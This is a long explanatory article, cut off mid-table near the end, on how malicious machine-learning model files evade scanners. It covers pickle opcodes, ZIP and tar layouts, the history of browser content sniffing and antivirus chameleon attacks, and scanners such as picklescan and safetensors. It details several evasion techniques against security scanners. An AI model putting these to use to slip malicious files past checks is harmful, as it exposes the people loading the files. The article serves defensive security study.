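# File-format spoofing in machine-learning model files

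## How programs decide what type a file is

A model file stores a machine-learning model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and sometimes its structure, settings or code. People share model files on public sites such as Hugging Face and open them with a loader, the software that turns the file back into a working model. Loaders include PyTorch's `torch.load` function and llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Some model formats hold only numbers and text, but others contain instructions that the loader carries out while it opens the file. An attacker who writes those instructions can run a program on the machine of anyone who loads the model.

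Hosting sites and companies run scanners that inspect model files without loading them and report whether they look dangerous. A scanner first has to identify a file's format, because a byte that means "call this function" in one format may be part of an ordinary weight in another. In file-format spoofing, an attacker makes this step fail by disguising a dangerous file as a harmless format, or by arranging its bytes so that the loader can read them but the scanner cannot.

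### Extension, magic bytes and structure

The easiest way for a program to guess a file's type is to check its extension, the end of the file's name, such as `.zip` or `.bin`. The program doesn't have to open the file to do this. Amirani, Toorani and Beheshti (2008), in *A New Approach to Content-based File Type Detection*, note that Microsoft's operating systems rely on extensions almost exclusively, and that anyone can defeat the test by renaming the file. Some formats don't require a particular extension. PKWARE's *ZIP File Format Specification* (2022) makes `.zip` optional and advises programs to go by the signatures inside the file. NumPy, the Python library for numerical arrays, recommends `.npy` for its own format but adds that this is "by no means a requirement". Extensions are even less reliable for machine-learning models, because model formats share them. Liu, Meng and colleagues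 (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found that one extension may cover several different file structures, each of which the loader can handle differently.

The next test looks for magic bytes, a fixed byte sequence, usually at the start of a file, that programs use to recognise its format. A Windows program, for example, starts with the letters `MZ`. This test takes little more work than the first, since the program only has to open the file and read a few bytes. Many Unix-based systems use it. But as Amirani and colleagues point out, not every format has magic bytes, the published lists of them disagree with one another, and no authority enforces them. A match shows only that certain bytes are in a certain place, because the test doesn't examine the rest of the file. An attacker can also change the magic bytes. If the loader never checks them, the altered file still opens, but the type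 detector misidentifies it.

The test that takes the most work is to parse the file according to the format's rules, following its lengths and offsets to check that each part is where it should be. Someone has to write and maintain a parser for each format, and the parser has to handle hostile input safely. A successful parse proves more than the simpler tests do, because it shows that this parser accepts the bytes as, say, a ZIP archive. But the file may also be valid in one or more other formats, which makes it a polyglot. Another program may read the same bytes differently, a discrepancy called a parser differential, and a well-formed file can still be malicious.

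Amirani and colleagues used the term "content-based" detection more loosely, for a statistical method. They counted how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a file, compressed those counts to 15 numbers, and trained a small neural network to identify the file type from them. The network correctly identified 177 of 180 test files of six common types, and mistook two Windows programs and one GIF image for PDFs. Shuffling a file's contents does not change the result. The researchers consider this a strength, and it may be one for their purpose, which included identifying fragments, but it is worrying for security because a shuffled file that no program could open gets the same label as the intact one. Byte counts measure how closely a file resembles others of a type, which is useful evidence, but they cannot establish what a loader will do.

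### Pickle, a file made of instructions

Much of the trouble with model files comes from pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, called opcodes, which Python carries out one after another.

Comments in Python's source code describe the machine that executes a pickle's opcodes. It has two storage areas, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile of objects that opcodes add to and remove from. The memo is a set of numbered slots for objects that later opcodes will use again. The machine has no loops or conditions, and it executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The object then on top of the stack is the result.

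Take a list that holds the numbers 1 and 2. Saved with version 2 of the format (Python calls the versions "protocols"), it comes to twelve bytes and eight opcodes:

| Byte position | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 2 | Notes the protocol version | empty |
| 2 | EMPTY_LIST | Pushes an empty list | `[]` |
| 3 | BINPUT 0 | Records the list in memo slot 0 | `[]` |
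| 5 | MARK | Pushes a marker | `[]`, marker |
| 6 | BININT1 1 | Pushes the number 1 | `[]`, marker, 1 |
| 8 | BININT1 2 | Pushes the number 2 | `[]`, marker, 1, 2 |
| 10 | APPENDS | Moves everything above the marker into the list | `[1, 2]` |
| 11 | STOP | Hands back the top item and halts | empty |

Python writes to memo slot 0 in case the same list appears more than once inside a larger object, but nothing here reads that slot again.

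None of these opcodes can do harm. The dangerous ones exist because pickle also has to save objects that have no dedicated opcode, such as instances of a programmer-defined class. For these, the pickle contains the name of a piece of Python code, which the machine fetches. GLOBAL reads a module name and an object name from the file, imports the module and puts the named object on the stack. STACK_GLOBAL does the same with names already on the stack. REDUCE then takes a callable object and its arguments off the stack, calls the object with those arguments and pushes the result. A few older or more specialised opcodes also import or call code. INST does both, OBJ and NEWOBJ create instances of a class, and BUILD can call a method that restores an object's state.

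GLOBAL looks up names with a method called `find_class`, which, despite its name, finds functions as well as classes, according to the manual for Python's *pickle*. So a pickle can call any function that Python can import, including those that run system commands. The file does not have to contain the function's code, since pickle stores functions by name. A scanner therefore has to infer what the code would do mostly from the names in the file.

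Harmless pickles routinely use the opcodes that import and call functions. One of the worked examples in Python's source saves the three-byte string `abc` under protocol 0. Because that protocol has no opcode for byte strings, the pickle imports a text-encoding function with GLOBAL and calls it with REDUCE. A scanner that flagged every import or call would therefore flag ordinary data and most models.

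Up to Python 2.2, the pickle instruction REDUCE could not call many functions unless a programmer had registered them as safe. Version 2.3 removed these checks and, according to the code comments, "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. The current manual includes a warning to unpickle only trusted data.

Pickles in the older protocols also lack a fixed opening that a type detector could look for. Python introduced the PROTO opcode with protocol 2, and since then a pickle is supposed to begin with it, as the byte 80 (in hexadecimal, like all byte values here) followed by the protocol number. Under protocols 0 and 1, the first byte is whichever opcode the contents require first. The two-item list above begins with an opening parenthesis under protocol 0 and a closing square bracket under protocol 1, and a pickle of a single number begins with a different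 character. A protocol 0 file can consist entirely of printable text. Current versions of Python still load all of these and detect the protocol automatically. Even the byte 80 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Python's disassembler goes through a stream of opcodes without checking that PROTO comes first.

The pickle format restricts the end of a file as little as the beginning. The loading function stops at the STOP opcode and, according to Python's documentation, ignores any bytes after it. A program can still use this trailing data. For example, one test in Python's source writes two pickles to one file and reads them back in order. A scanner that stops at the first STOP therefore examines everything read by a program that loads one pickle, but only part of what is read by a program that loads several.

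### The layout of a ZIP archive

Many model files are ZIP archives that contain a pickle or a file in some other format. A ZIP archive is a container, a file that holds other files, here called members. PKWARE, the company that created the ZIP format, has published the format's rules since 1989.

In a ZIP archive, each member's data is preceded by a local header. The header starts with the bytes 50 4B 03 04, the first two of which spell `PK`, for the format's inventor, Phil Katz. It then gives the compression method, a set of flags, a checksum, the member's size before and after compression, and its name. The central directory follows the last member and has one entry per member. Each entry repeats most of the local header and adds that header's position in the file. The final part of the archive is the end of central directory record, which gives the number of entries and the directory's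 size and position, and can hold a comment of up to 65,535 bytes.

A proper ZIP reader starts at the end of the file, where it finds the end record. It follows that record to the central directory, and each directory entry to its member. This layout dates from the time of floppy disks and let a program delete or replace a member by adding a new directory at the end, without rewriting the whole archive. The old member's bytes then stay in the file with no entry pointing to them. So even an archive edited without malicious intent can contain a member that a program will find if it scans from the front for local headers, but miss if it follows the directory.

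It also means that a ZIP file does not have to start with the familiar opening bytes. The Library of Congress' *ZIP File Format (PKWARE)*, an entry in its catalogue of digital formats, notes that most ZIP files begin with a local header but do not have to. It adds that the specification requires exactly one end record without explicitly requiring it to be the last thing in the file. Self-extracting archives begin with a small program that unpacks the rest, so on Windows their first bytes are `MZ`. Such a file is a legitimate polyglot, which Windows runs as a program and a ZIP reader opens as an archive.

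The checksum in each header is a CRC-32, a four-byte number that the writing program computes from the member's uncompressed data. A program that reads the file can recompute the checksum and compare the two, but a program that skips this check will accept a member with the wrong checksum. PKWARE requires a CRC-32 for every member. It guards only against accidental damage, because anyone who changes a member on purpose can also replace its checksum.

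The flags are sixteen bits that specify how a reading program should treat the member. Bit 0 marks the member as encrypted, but setting it does not encrypt the data. Bit 11 marks the name as UTF-8 text. Bit 3 is used when the writing program did not know the checksum and sizes in advance because it was sending the archive out as a stream. The local header then has zeros in those fields, and the true values follow the data and appear again in the central directory. The local header and central directory may therefore legitimately differ, so a checker has to know which differences the format allows rather than reject every mismatch.

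### The common model formats

The table lists the usual extensions of nine formats, their magic bytes and whether loading a file can run code. A "no" in the last column means the format has no way to call code, but a bug in the loader may still let an attacker use a malformed file to take control of the loader.

| Format | Usual extension | Magic bytes | Can loading run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pickle | `.pkl`, `.pickle` | None in protocols 0 and 1; 80 and the protocol number from protocol 2 | Yes |
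| PyTorch ZIP | `.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin` | Usually 50 4B 03 04 (ZIP) | Yes, through the pickle inside |
| Old PyTorch tar | `.pt`, `.pth`, `.tar` | None at the start; most tar files have `ustar` at byte 257 | Yes, through the pickle inside |
| NumPy | `.npy`; `.npz` for several arrays | 93 and `NUMPY`; `.npz` is a ZIP archive | Only if an array holds Python objects and the loader permits pickle |
| joblib | `.joblib`, `.pkl` | None of its own; a compressed file has those of the compressor | Yes, it extends pickle |
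| Keras | `.keras` | Usually 50 4B 03 04 (ZIP) | Yes, if the model stores Python code and the loader accepts it |
| HDF5 | `.h5`, `.hdf5` | 89 `HDF` 0D 0A 1A 0A, at byte 0, 512, 1024, 2048 and so on | HDF5 itself no; a Keras model inside it can |
| Safetensors | `.safetensors` | None | No |
| GGUF | `.gguf` | `GGUF` | No |

Several rows of the table involve pickle. Liu and colleagues traced the loading functions of popular machine-learning libraries and found five libraries whose functions can call pickle directly or indirectly: NumPy, joblib (a Python library for saving large objects), PyTorch, TensorFlow with Keras, and NeMo (Nvidia's toolkit for building models). The pickle data may be wrapped in one or more other layers. For example, a joblib file can be a gzip-compressed pickle, in which case its first bytes identify only the gzip compression.

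Safetensors files are among the safest model files, but they have no fixed signature. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes safetensors as a pure data format, which Hugging Face introduced to replace PyTorch's pickle files. Each file starts with a short prefix that gives the length of a text header. The header lists each block of numbers with its name, shape, type and position, and the numbers follow. Because header lengths differ from model to model, so do the first bytes of the file. The oldest pickle files, which are among the most dangerous, also lack a fixed opening sequence, so a detector that relies on magic bytes has nothing to match in either format. To tell them apart, it has to read further into the file or trust the extension.

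### Scanner and loader

A pickle scanner may read the same opcodes as a pickle loader, but it lists them instead of executing them. For this reason, Python's documentation recommends inspecting an untrusted pickle with the disassembler rather than the loader. The scanner's report is a judgment about the file and doesn't change its bytes, so what happens when someone opens the file still depends on the loader.

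NumPy stores an array of Python objects in a `.npy` file as a pickle, and its documentation warns that loading one can execute arbitrary code. Since version 1.16.3, NumPy's loading function has rejected such arrays unless the user chooses to allow them, a change made in response to the vulnerability CVE-2019-6446. A file that could run a program under the earlier default therefore produces an error message under the later one, and a scanner that examines only the file cannot determine which will happen.

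A scanner has to predict how another program will read a file, and often how several programs in several versions will. Following the specification correctly is not enough. For example, a scanner may decide that a self-extracting archive is not a ZIP file because the first bytes are wrong, but a loader that searches for the end record will open it anyway. A scanner that parses more strictly than the loader may also give up partway through a file. This strictness helps only if the surrounding system fails closed, blocking any file whose scan doesn't finish. If the system fails open and lets the file through, the loader will read the part that the scanner never reached.

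## 2009 to 2012: browsers and antivirus programs misjudge file types

Attackers disguised files in these ways before model files became a target. A website that accepts uploads checks each file with a filter, and a visitor's browser opens the file later. The filter corresponds to a model scanner and the browser to a loader. The attacker needs a file that the filter classifies as harmless but the browser runs as a program.

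### Content sniffing in browsers

A web server labels each file it sends with a MIME type, such as `image/gif` for a picture or `text/html` for a web page. Some servers send the wrong label, and others send none. The doctoral thesis *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis* (Caballero Bayerri, 2010) reported that about 1% of responses had no label. Browsers therefore examined the file's contents and sometimes overrode the label, a practice called content sniffing. A browser that guessed the type correctly could display pages that its competitors could not, so once one company added content sniffing, the others had to follow.

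Browsers did the most harm when they mistook a file for HTML, the language of web pages, because HTML can contain scripts. A browser runs a script with the permissions of the site it came from, so a script inside an uploaded picture could act on that site as whoever viewed the picture. Security researchers call this kind of attack cross-site scripting.

Developers knew of the problem by the mid-2000s. Caballero Bayerri mentions a 2004 blog post about a file that was both a JPEG image and HTML. Wladimir Palant wrote in *the hazards of mime sniffing* (2007) that Mozilla's add-ons site had fixed the problem by re-encoding every uploaded image, which strips out any HTML.

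In 2009 Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song published the first systematic study of content sniffing, *Secure Content Sniffing for Web Browsers, or How to Stop Papers from Reviewing Themselves*. The subtitle refers to HotCRP, a web program that academic conferences use to manage submissions. HotCRP accepted a paper if its first five bytes were those of a PDF or PostScript document. Internet Explorer 7 also had a signature for PostScript, but gave priority to any HTML tags it found in the content. A valid PostScript paper could contain HTML in a comment. If a reviewer opened such a paper in Internet Explorer 7, a script in the HTML could submit a glowing review in the reviewer's name. The researchers called such a file a chameleon document.

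Wikipedia had a more careful filter. It compared the start of each file with a list of permitted formats, searched the first 1,024 bytes for forbidden HTML tags, and looked for JavaScript. But its test for GIF images required fewer matching characters than Internet Explorer's, so it accepted some files as GIFs that the browser did not treat as GIFs. Its denylist contained only 8 of the 33 tags it needed, and its JavaScript patterns missed at least one way of including a script. Barth reported the flaw to the developers, and they improved the filter. Wikipedia was less exposed because it served uploads from a separate domain, where a script could not act on the main site. MediaWiki, the software that ran Wikipedia and more than 750 other English-language sites, did not do this by default.

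### Modelling the guesses

To find such files automatically, the researchers expressed the site's filter and the browser's file-type check as logical conditions. The condition accept(x) is true if the filter lets file x in, and html(x) is true if the browser treats x as HTML. Any file that satisfies accept(x) ∧ html(x) can carry an attack. A constraint solver can look for such a file by searching for values that meet both conditions.

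The researchers wrote accept(x) by hand from HotCRP's rules and those of the Unix `file` tool, which MediaWiki's filter used indirectly. Internet Explorer 7 and Safari 3.1 were harder because their makers had not published the sniffing source code. The researchers ran each browser's compiled sniffing function on a sample file and recorded the condition it tested at each branch, such as whether the data contained a certain tag. They then reversed one condition, used the solver to produce a file that met the changed set of conditions, and ran the function on that file. Each new run could reveal another path through the code. The researchers built html(x) by using "or" to join the paths that classified a file as HTML.

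Starting from seven sample files and spending six hours on each, they recorded 948 paths through Internet Explorer's code and 1,558 through Safari's. The solver found disguises for PDF and PostScript against HotCRP's filter in Internet Explorer, but none in Safari. It found six exploitable types in each browser against filters based on `file`. The lack of results for HotCRP and Safari is weaker evidence than the successes, because anyone can check a disguised file by opening it in the browser, whereas a time-limited search over strings of at most 64 bytes may have missed a path.

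The browsers also disagreed with one another. In *Harmonize content sniffing in HTML 5 and Firefox*, a bug report to Mozilla, Barth listed the magic bytes that each one required:

| Format | Internet Explorer 7 | Firefox 3 | Safari 3.1 | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | First 8 bytes of the PNG signature | First 4 bytes | No signature | First 8 bytes |
| GIF | `GIF87` or `GIF89`, in any case | `GIF8`, in any case | No signature | `GIF87a` or `GIF89a` |
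| PostScript | `%!` | `%!PS-Adobe-` or `%! PS-Adobe-` | No signature | `%!PS-Adobe-` |

No filter could match all of these rules. A filter that accepted every file Firefox recognised as a GIF would also accept some that Internet Explorer did not recognise as GIFs and might treat as HTML.

### Safer sniffing

Browser makers could have stopped sniffing altogether. In *WebBlaze*, the slides for a 2010 talk, Song said this would break about 1% of web responses, and noted that when a page works in Internet Explorer but fails in Firefox, Firefox gets the blame. Site owners could protect themselves by serving uploads from a separate domain or by telling the browser to download them instead of displaying them. *Mime sniffing* (2009), a note on the Chromium browser, describes these as the only defences a site had.

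Barth, Caballero and Song proposed that browsers keep sniffing but follow two rules. The more important rule forbids a browser to change a type that cannot run scripts into one that can. In a draft standard for the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards, Barth classed such a change as privilege escalation because the file gains powers that the server did not give it. The other rule forbids any format's signature to share its opening bytes with HTML's, so a file that starts like a PostScript document can never match HTML, whatever comes later.

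Chrome adopted both rules. Internet Explorer 8 adopted part of the first and stopped converting images to HTML, and the HTML 5 working group took up the principles. Mozilla accepted Barth's patch, which aligned Firefox's signatures for PNG, GIF and PostScript with the HTML 5 draft. Today's standard, WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, credits the three researchers. It lets a browser change a file's image label only to another image type. The browser may guess HTML only if the server's label is missing or meaningless, the site has not switched sniffing off, and the file starts with an HTML tag, ignoring any white space before it.

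The standard reduced the danger but did not make all programs agree. *Tug-of-War* (2017) still found discrepancies in how Opera and Firefox handled content, and describes them as almost inevitable because there are more than a thousand MIME types. Upload filters can also differ from browsers. According to the slides *MIME Types, XSS as a module and XSS as a standard*, Joomla, a program for running websites, blocked HTML uploads, but some HTML files got through because the library it used to identify them had different rules for HTML than browsers did.

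### Chameleon attacks on antivirus programs

An antivirus scanner has a harder task than the filter because it has to recognise many more formats, including programs and archives. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov (2012) tested 36 antivirus products and found 45 exploits. Every product was vulnerable to at least some of them.

The two researchers used very simple malware, such as EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus companies have agreed to detect. They counted an exploit as successful if a scanner detected the original file but missed the altered one, and if at least one real application could still open the altered file correctly. Because the malicious code stayed the same and the scanner had detected it in the original file, a missing virus signature could not explain a failure.

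Jana and Shmatikov used the term "chameleon attacks" for the 21 exploits that made a scanner infer the wrong file type. All 36 scanners inferred the type from a file's content and ignored its extension, so renaming a file was not one of these attacks.

Most of their explanations concern ClamAV, whose source code is public. ClamAV checked each file against an ordered list of signatures, each giving some magic bytes and their expected position, and stopped at the first match. For a disguise to work, the signatures of the real and false types must be able to coexist in one file, the scanner must check the false one first, and the intended application must still open the file.

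Tar archives met these conditions easily. Their magic bytes are at position 257, and the first 100 bytes hold the name of the first member, which the creator of the archive can choose. Before checking for tar, ClamAV checked for a chat program's settings file, which it recognised by nine characters at position 0. If the member name began with those characters, ClamAV treated the archive as a settings file, did not unpack it and missed the virus inside. The tar program still extracted the archive as usual. Only one other scanner failed on this disguise, but 16 failed when a tar archive was disguised as a ZIP file.

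Another exploit made an infected RAR archive look like a Windows program by changing its first two bytes. The RAR program repaired the damaged archive and extracted the virus. Jana and Shmatikov write that no scanner detected the virus, but their table lists only 33 of the 36 scanners as vulnerable. ClamAV also skipped some formats, such as MPEG video, because no major virus affected them, so an archive with an MPEG signature at the front escaped scanning.

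These results also show that the rule Barth and colleagues proposed for browsers works only for formats that browsers can identify by their opening bytes. As Jana and Shmatikov point out, a tar archive can begin with almost anything, including another format's signature, so no set of opening signatures can distinguish tar archives from all other formats.

### Werewolf attacks

The other 24 exploits let the scanner recognise the file type but made it parse the file incorrectly. Jana and Shmatikov called these parser differentials "werewolf attacks".

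The most successful exploit evaded 35 of the 36 scanners. It used a tar archive containing a clean file followed by an infected one. Each file in a tar archive has a header containing a checksum and the file's length, which programs use to find the next header. In the altered archive, the first header gave the wrong length. Most scanners did not verify the checksum, so they used the wrong length, landed in the middle of the second header and never found the infected file. The tar program detected the bad checksum, skipped the header and searched for the next occurrence of tar's magic bytes, which led it to the infected file.

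The tar program used the checksum to determine where to look next in the file. The scanners ignored the checksum, so they lost track of the part that the tar program went on to extract. Ignoring it can seem cautious, because a virus may be in a damaged archive and a scanner without the check should accept more files.

Other werewolf attacks relied on equally small differences:

| What is unusual about the file | What the intended program does | Scanners that missed the virus, of 36 |
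|---|---|---|
| A tar header gives a length greater than the whole archive | GNU tar prints a warning and extracts the contents | 29 |
| A gzip file contains two compressed streams | gzip joins them | 20 |
| A ZIP archive follows a tar archive in the same file | The tar and ZIP programs extract different contents | 20 |
| Unrelated bytes precede a ZIP archive | unzip skips them | 12 |
| A Linux program's header states the wrong byte order | Linux does not check that field | 12 |

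Jana and Shmatikov found many of these differences with an automatic test. It changed one header field of a clean file by 1 and checked whether the intended application still accepted the file. If so, it made the same change to an infected file and submitted that file to the scanners. They applied the test to three formats and found parsing errors in 21 products.

The exploits varied greatly in how many products they fooled. Two of the 45 worked against only one product each, and a product fooled by one exploit might catch another. The researchers also ran the scanners through VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. It used command-line versions, which could not observe what a file did on a user's computer. Jana and Shmatikov argue that this is a fair model of scanners on mail servers and networks, which have the same limitation, and three of their exploits got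 past Gmail's scanner.

### Remedies that fail

Changing the order of ClamAV's signatures would stop particular disguises, but Jana and Shmatikov expected it to create others. They saw more promise in scanning a file as every type whose signature it matches. An attacker could overload such a scanner with files that match many types, so it would have to reject files with an abnormal number of matches. Changing a file's extension to match the type the scanner detects does not help much, because users can open the file with any program.

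Jana and Shmatikov argue that a better parser cannot stop werewolf attacks when one scanner protects many computers. Applications also open files that break the specification, each in its own way. The scanner cannot block all such files, since by one estimate up to 68% of the Windows programs in circulation deviate from their format's specification. It would have to reproduce the behaviour of every application and version on the protected computers, including their bugs. When the researchers opened the tar archive with the excessive length, GNU tar extracted it and 7-Zip could not. File Roller, a graphical front end for GNU tar, also failed because it treated GNU tar's warning as an error.

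The other remedies they considered have narrower uses. Rewriting a file into a clean form requires parsing it first. Using several scanners helps until an attacker combines several exploits in one file. Opening the file in a virtual copy of the user's computer avoids the need to imitate a parser, but the copy has to match the real machine exactly and respond to prompts as the user would. A scanner on the user's own computer can examine files after an application has unpacked them, which defeats the attacks on archives. It doesn't help with Word documents, which the application parses internally. ClamAV, running in this mode, missed an infected Word file when OpenOffice opened it.

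In Jana and Shmatikov's preferred design, only the application parses the file. It does so in a process with few permissions, because a malicious file may attack the parser itself. It then sends the result to the scanner and continues only if the scanner approves. A simpler alternative is for both programs to use the same parsing library. ClamAV read gzip files with a library closely related to the gzip program, and the gzip attacks failed against it. This still requires finding out which library the application uses and keeping up with its versions.

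### Four kinds of polyglot

A chameleon needs only another format's magic bytes in the right place and may be invalid in that format, while a polyglot has to work in both formats. Ange Albertini, a security researcher who specialises in unusual files, distinguishes four ways of combining formats, each depending on something the formats allow.

In a concatenation, one complete file follows another. The first format must allow trailing data, and the second must allow other bytes before it. Jana and Shmatikov combined tar and ZIP this way. ZIP works well as the second file because programs that read ZIP files start from the end.

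A parasite is a file that sits entirely inside another file, the host, in an area that the host's reader skips, such as a comment or metadata field. HotCRP's self-reviewing papers worked this way, with HTML inside a PostScript comment. The host format must have a field that can hold arbitrary bytes, and the parasite's format must allow the host's data before and after the parasite.

In a zipper, pieces of the two files alternate, and each format's reader treats the other file's pieces as comments. Both formats therefore need blocks that a reader can skip.

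A chimera has separate headers for its two formats but a single body of data that both use. Both formats must store that data in the same encoding. For example, a PDF can hold a JPEG-compressed picture, so the same compressed data can serve as a picture in a PDF and as a JPEG image.

Two formats that require different magic bytes at position 0 cannot share a file in any of these ways. The risk comes from formats with a flexible beginning or end. *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* (2016) describes similar attacks in which the browser interprets the content as a type other than HTML. Polyglot detection has since become a research subject, with classifiers in 2024 and 2025 that learn to identify file types from bytes.

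### Today's catalogue entries

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogues that cover these attacks. ATT&CK lists attackers' techniques, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the flaws that make them possible.

The ATT&CK entry is T1036.008, "Masquerade File Type", a sub-technique of MITRE's *Masquerading*. It covers changes to a file's signature, extension, icon or contents that make a malicious file look legitimate. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's copy of the entry, *T1036.008 Masquerade File Type*, shows that it also includes polyglots. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Masquerading via File Type Modification* recommends looking for files whose header contradicts their claimed type. This catches a renamed program but can miss a polyglot, because its header may be genuine for the type it claims.

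CWE has separate entries for the two underlying mistakes. CWE-646 covers programs that rely on the name or extension of a file from an outside source. CWE-436, MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict*, covers cases in which one product handles an input differently from another and acts wrongly as a result. The University of Bamberg's *CWE-436* reproduces the extended description, which lists antivirus software, proxies and firewalls as typical places for such conflicts. CVEFeed's *CWE-436* (2006) dates the entry to July 2006, before the studies of browsers and antivirus programs. Its example comes from network security, where operating systems handled unusual packets so differently that intrusion detectors could not reliably recognise certain attacks. The entry also fits the ZIP archives that researchers reported in 2025, which model loaders could open but scanners could not read.

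## 2011 to 2023: pickle becomes a model format, and scanners and safetensors respond

While antivirus companies were dealing with disguised archives, machine-learning developers were adopting pickle, a format with a more basic security problem that was already publicly known. In 2011, Marco Slaviero presented a guide to exploiting pickle in his talk *Sour Pickles* at the Black Hat security conference. The page for the first release of the scanner picklescan, *Python Pickle Malware Scanner*, lists that talk and warnings by other authors from 2013, 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2022.

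Developers used pickle anyway because it was convenient. Most machine-learning work happens in Python, and pickle comes with Python and can save almost any Python object (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PICKLEBALL*, 2025). PyTorch and other popular libraries built their saving functions on it. Pickle also let people stop training a model and resume later, according to the security company Trail of Bits (*Never a dill moment*, 2021). Reloading only your own files carries little risk, but public model hubs made it normal to load files from strangers. On Hugging Face, which became the largest hub, Kellas and colleagues counted 2,296 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in early 2023 and 16,661 in March 2025. By January 2026, the site had about 2.1 million models in total, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, 2026).

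In January 2021 Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and of PyTorch Hub, an index of shared models. The maintainers replied that they would consider adding warnings. They checked submitted models for quality and usefulness but did not carefully audit the code, and they considered it the user's job to make sure a model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits thought this was not enough. Users would have to inspect the model file itself, because an attacker could add instructions to a legitimate file while its published source code still looked clean. A trial run might also reveal nothing, since the hidden program could be made to act only at certain times of day or on certain computers.

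### Fickling

Trail of Bits released a tool for this, Fickling, with the 2021 article. Fickling runs pickles symbolically on its own version of the machine that executes them. Where Python would call a function, Fickling writes the call as a line of Python code and continues. The user gets a readable program equivalent to what the loader would run. An added call to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code, appears on its own line.

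Fickling can also check this program for suspicious calls. When Trail of Bits ran the check on a harmless list, Fickling reported no overtly unsafe code but warned that the file might still be unsafe. The warning is reasonable because importing a Python module runs its code, so GLOBAL can do harm even if no REDUCE follows. Fickling's output is correct only if its machine handles every opcode as Python does.

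### picklescan's procedure

Matthieu Maitre started picklescan in 2022. Hugging Face says it joined the project, in partnership with Microsoft, because it had already written a similar tool for its own use. The first release used the example of a model that Yannic Kilcher had uploaded to Hugging Face as "totally-harmless-model". picklescan reported that the model's pickle imported `eval`. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site also shows visitors each pickle's imports.

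Until its developers changed several steps in 2025, picklescan worked roughly as follows:

| Step | What picklescan did | What the step depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a parser | Sent files with extensions such as `.bin` to a PyTorch parser | The file's name |
| 2. Open the archive | Read ZIP archives with Python's `zipfile` module | Error-free parsing |
| 3. Choose members | Used extensions to pick which members to scan | The members' names |
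| 4. List the imports | Validated the pickle, then listed the names it imported | Error-free parsing |
| 5. Compare the names | Looked them up in a denylist and an allowlist | Complete lists and exact matching |
| 6. Report | Returned 0 for no malware found, 1 for malware and 2 for a failed scan | The calling program's response to a 2 |

Picklescan used a file's extension to choose a parser. If the PyTorch parser failed, picklescan stopped with an error instead of trying to read the file as a plain pickle, according to Corgea's *Picklescan Bypass is Possible via File Extension Mismatch*. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, points out that PyTorch itself identifies a file by its contents, so the scanner and the loader could choose different parsers for the same file. Picklescan also relied on extensions when selecting which files to scan inside an archive.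 Fluid Attacks' *Remote File Inclusion In picklescan* recommends scanning every file in the archive, whatever its extension.

In the fourth step, picklescan had to find the imported names without executing the pickle. This is simple for GLOBAL, but for STACK_GLOBAL picklescan had to search the preceding opcodes for the names. It also needed the whole pickle to be valid. Zanki, of the security company ReversingLabs, says in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* that picklescan validated a pickle before scanning it, while a loader runs each opcode as it reads it. If a pickle is damaged near the end, the loader may run a malicious call before it reaches the damage.

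The fifth step marked names on the denylist as dangerous, names on the allowlist as safe, and names on neither list as suspicious. Users had to do much of the work of checking suspicious names themselves. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model from the flair library, downloaded more than a million times, in which Hugging Face's scanner marked some imports as suspicious. They found that the model was harmless by reviewing its operations and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

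A denylist also requires its maintainers to anticipate every dangerous function in Python and in any library the user may have installed. JFrog, which sells a scanning service, acknowledges this but prefers a well-maintained denylist because a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to switch it off. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) instead introduced an allowlist of imports that Fickling can enforce while a pickle loads. Users notice when a gap in an allowlist blocks a harmless model, but they may never find out that a gap in a denylist let a malicious one through.

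picklescan borrowed its result codes from ClamAV, and it depended on a condition that Jana and Shmatikov had considered unrealistic for antivirus scanners in 2012. As JFrog puts it, picklescan had to interpret files exactly as PyTorch would. This was a smaller task than imitating every application on a network, but in 2025 researchers got malicious files past several of the steps in the table.

### ModelScan

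Protect AI released ModelScan in 2023 to cover more formats. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes it as the first model scanner to support several formats, namely pickle, H5 (the HDF5 files that Keras uses) and SavedModel (a TensorFlow format). Picklescan's documentation later recommended ModelScan for more general scanning.

Running both picklescan and ModelScan gives less protection than it seems to, because they can make the same mistakes. OSV's vulnerability record *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) describes an error in how picklescan searched for the names used by STACK_GLOBAL, and ModelScan had the same error.

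### The layout of a safetensors file

In September 2022, Hugging Face also released safetensors, a format designed to have no imports for a scanner to look for. Nicolas Patry developed the format, which stores blocks of numbers called tensors.

According to the Safetensors format description, the length prefix is the first 8 bytes of the file and holds a whole number, N, with the least significant byte first. The next N bytes are a JSON header, which gives each tensor's start and end positions, counted from the end of the header, not from the start of the file. The header can also hold free-form text about the model.

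The library's source code, Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, checks these parts against one another. It rejects a header longer than 100 million bytes. It sorts the tensors by position and requires the first to start at 0 and each later one to start exactly where the previous one ended, so there can be no gaps or overlaps. Each tensor's length must equal the number of values in its shape multiplied by the size of one value. Finally, if E is the end position of the last tensor and L is the length of the file in bytes, the library requires

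8 + N + E = L.

Together these checks mean that every byte after the header belongs to exactly one tensor.

One of the library's own tests uses a file with a single tensor, a two-by-two table of zeros:

| Byte positions | Content | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 60 | 8 |
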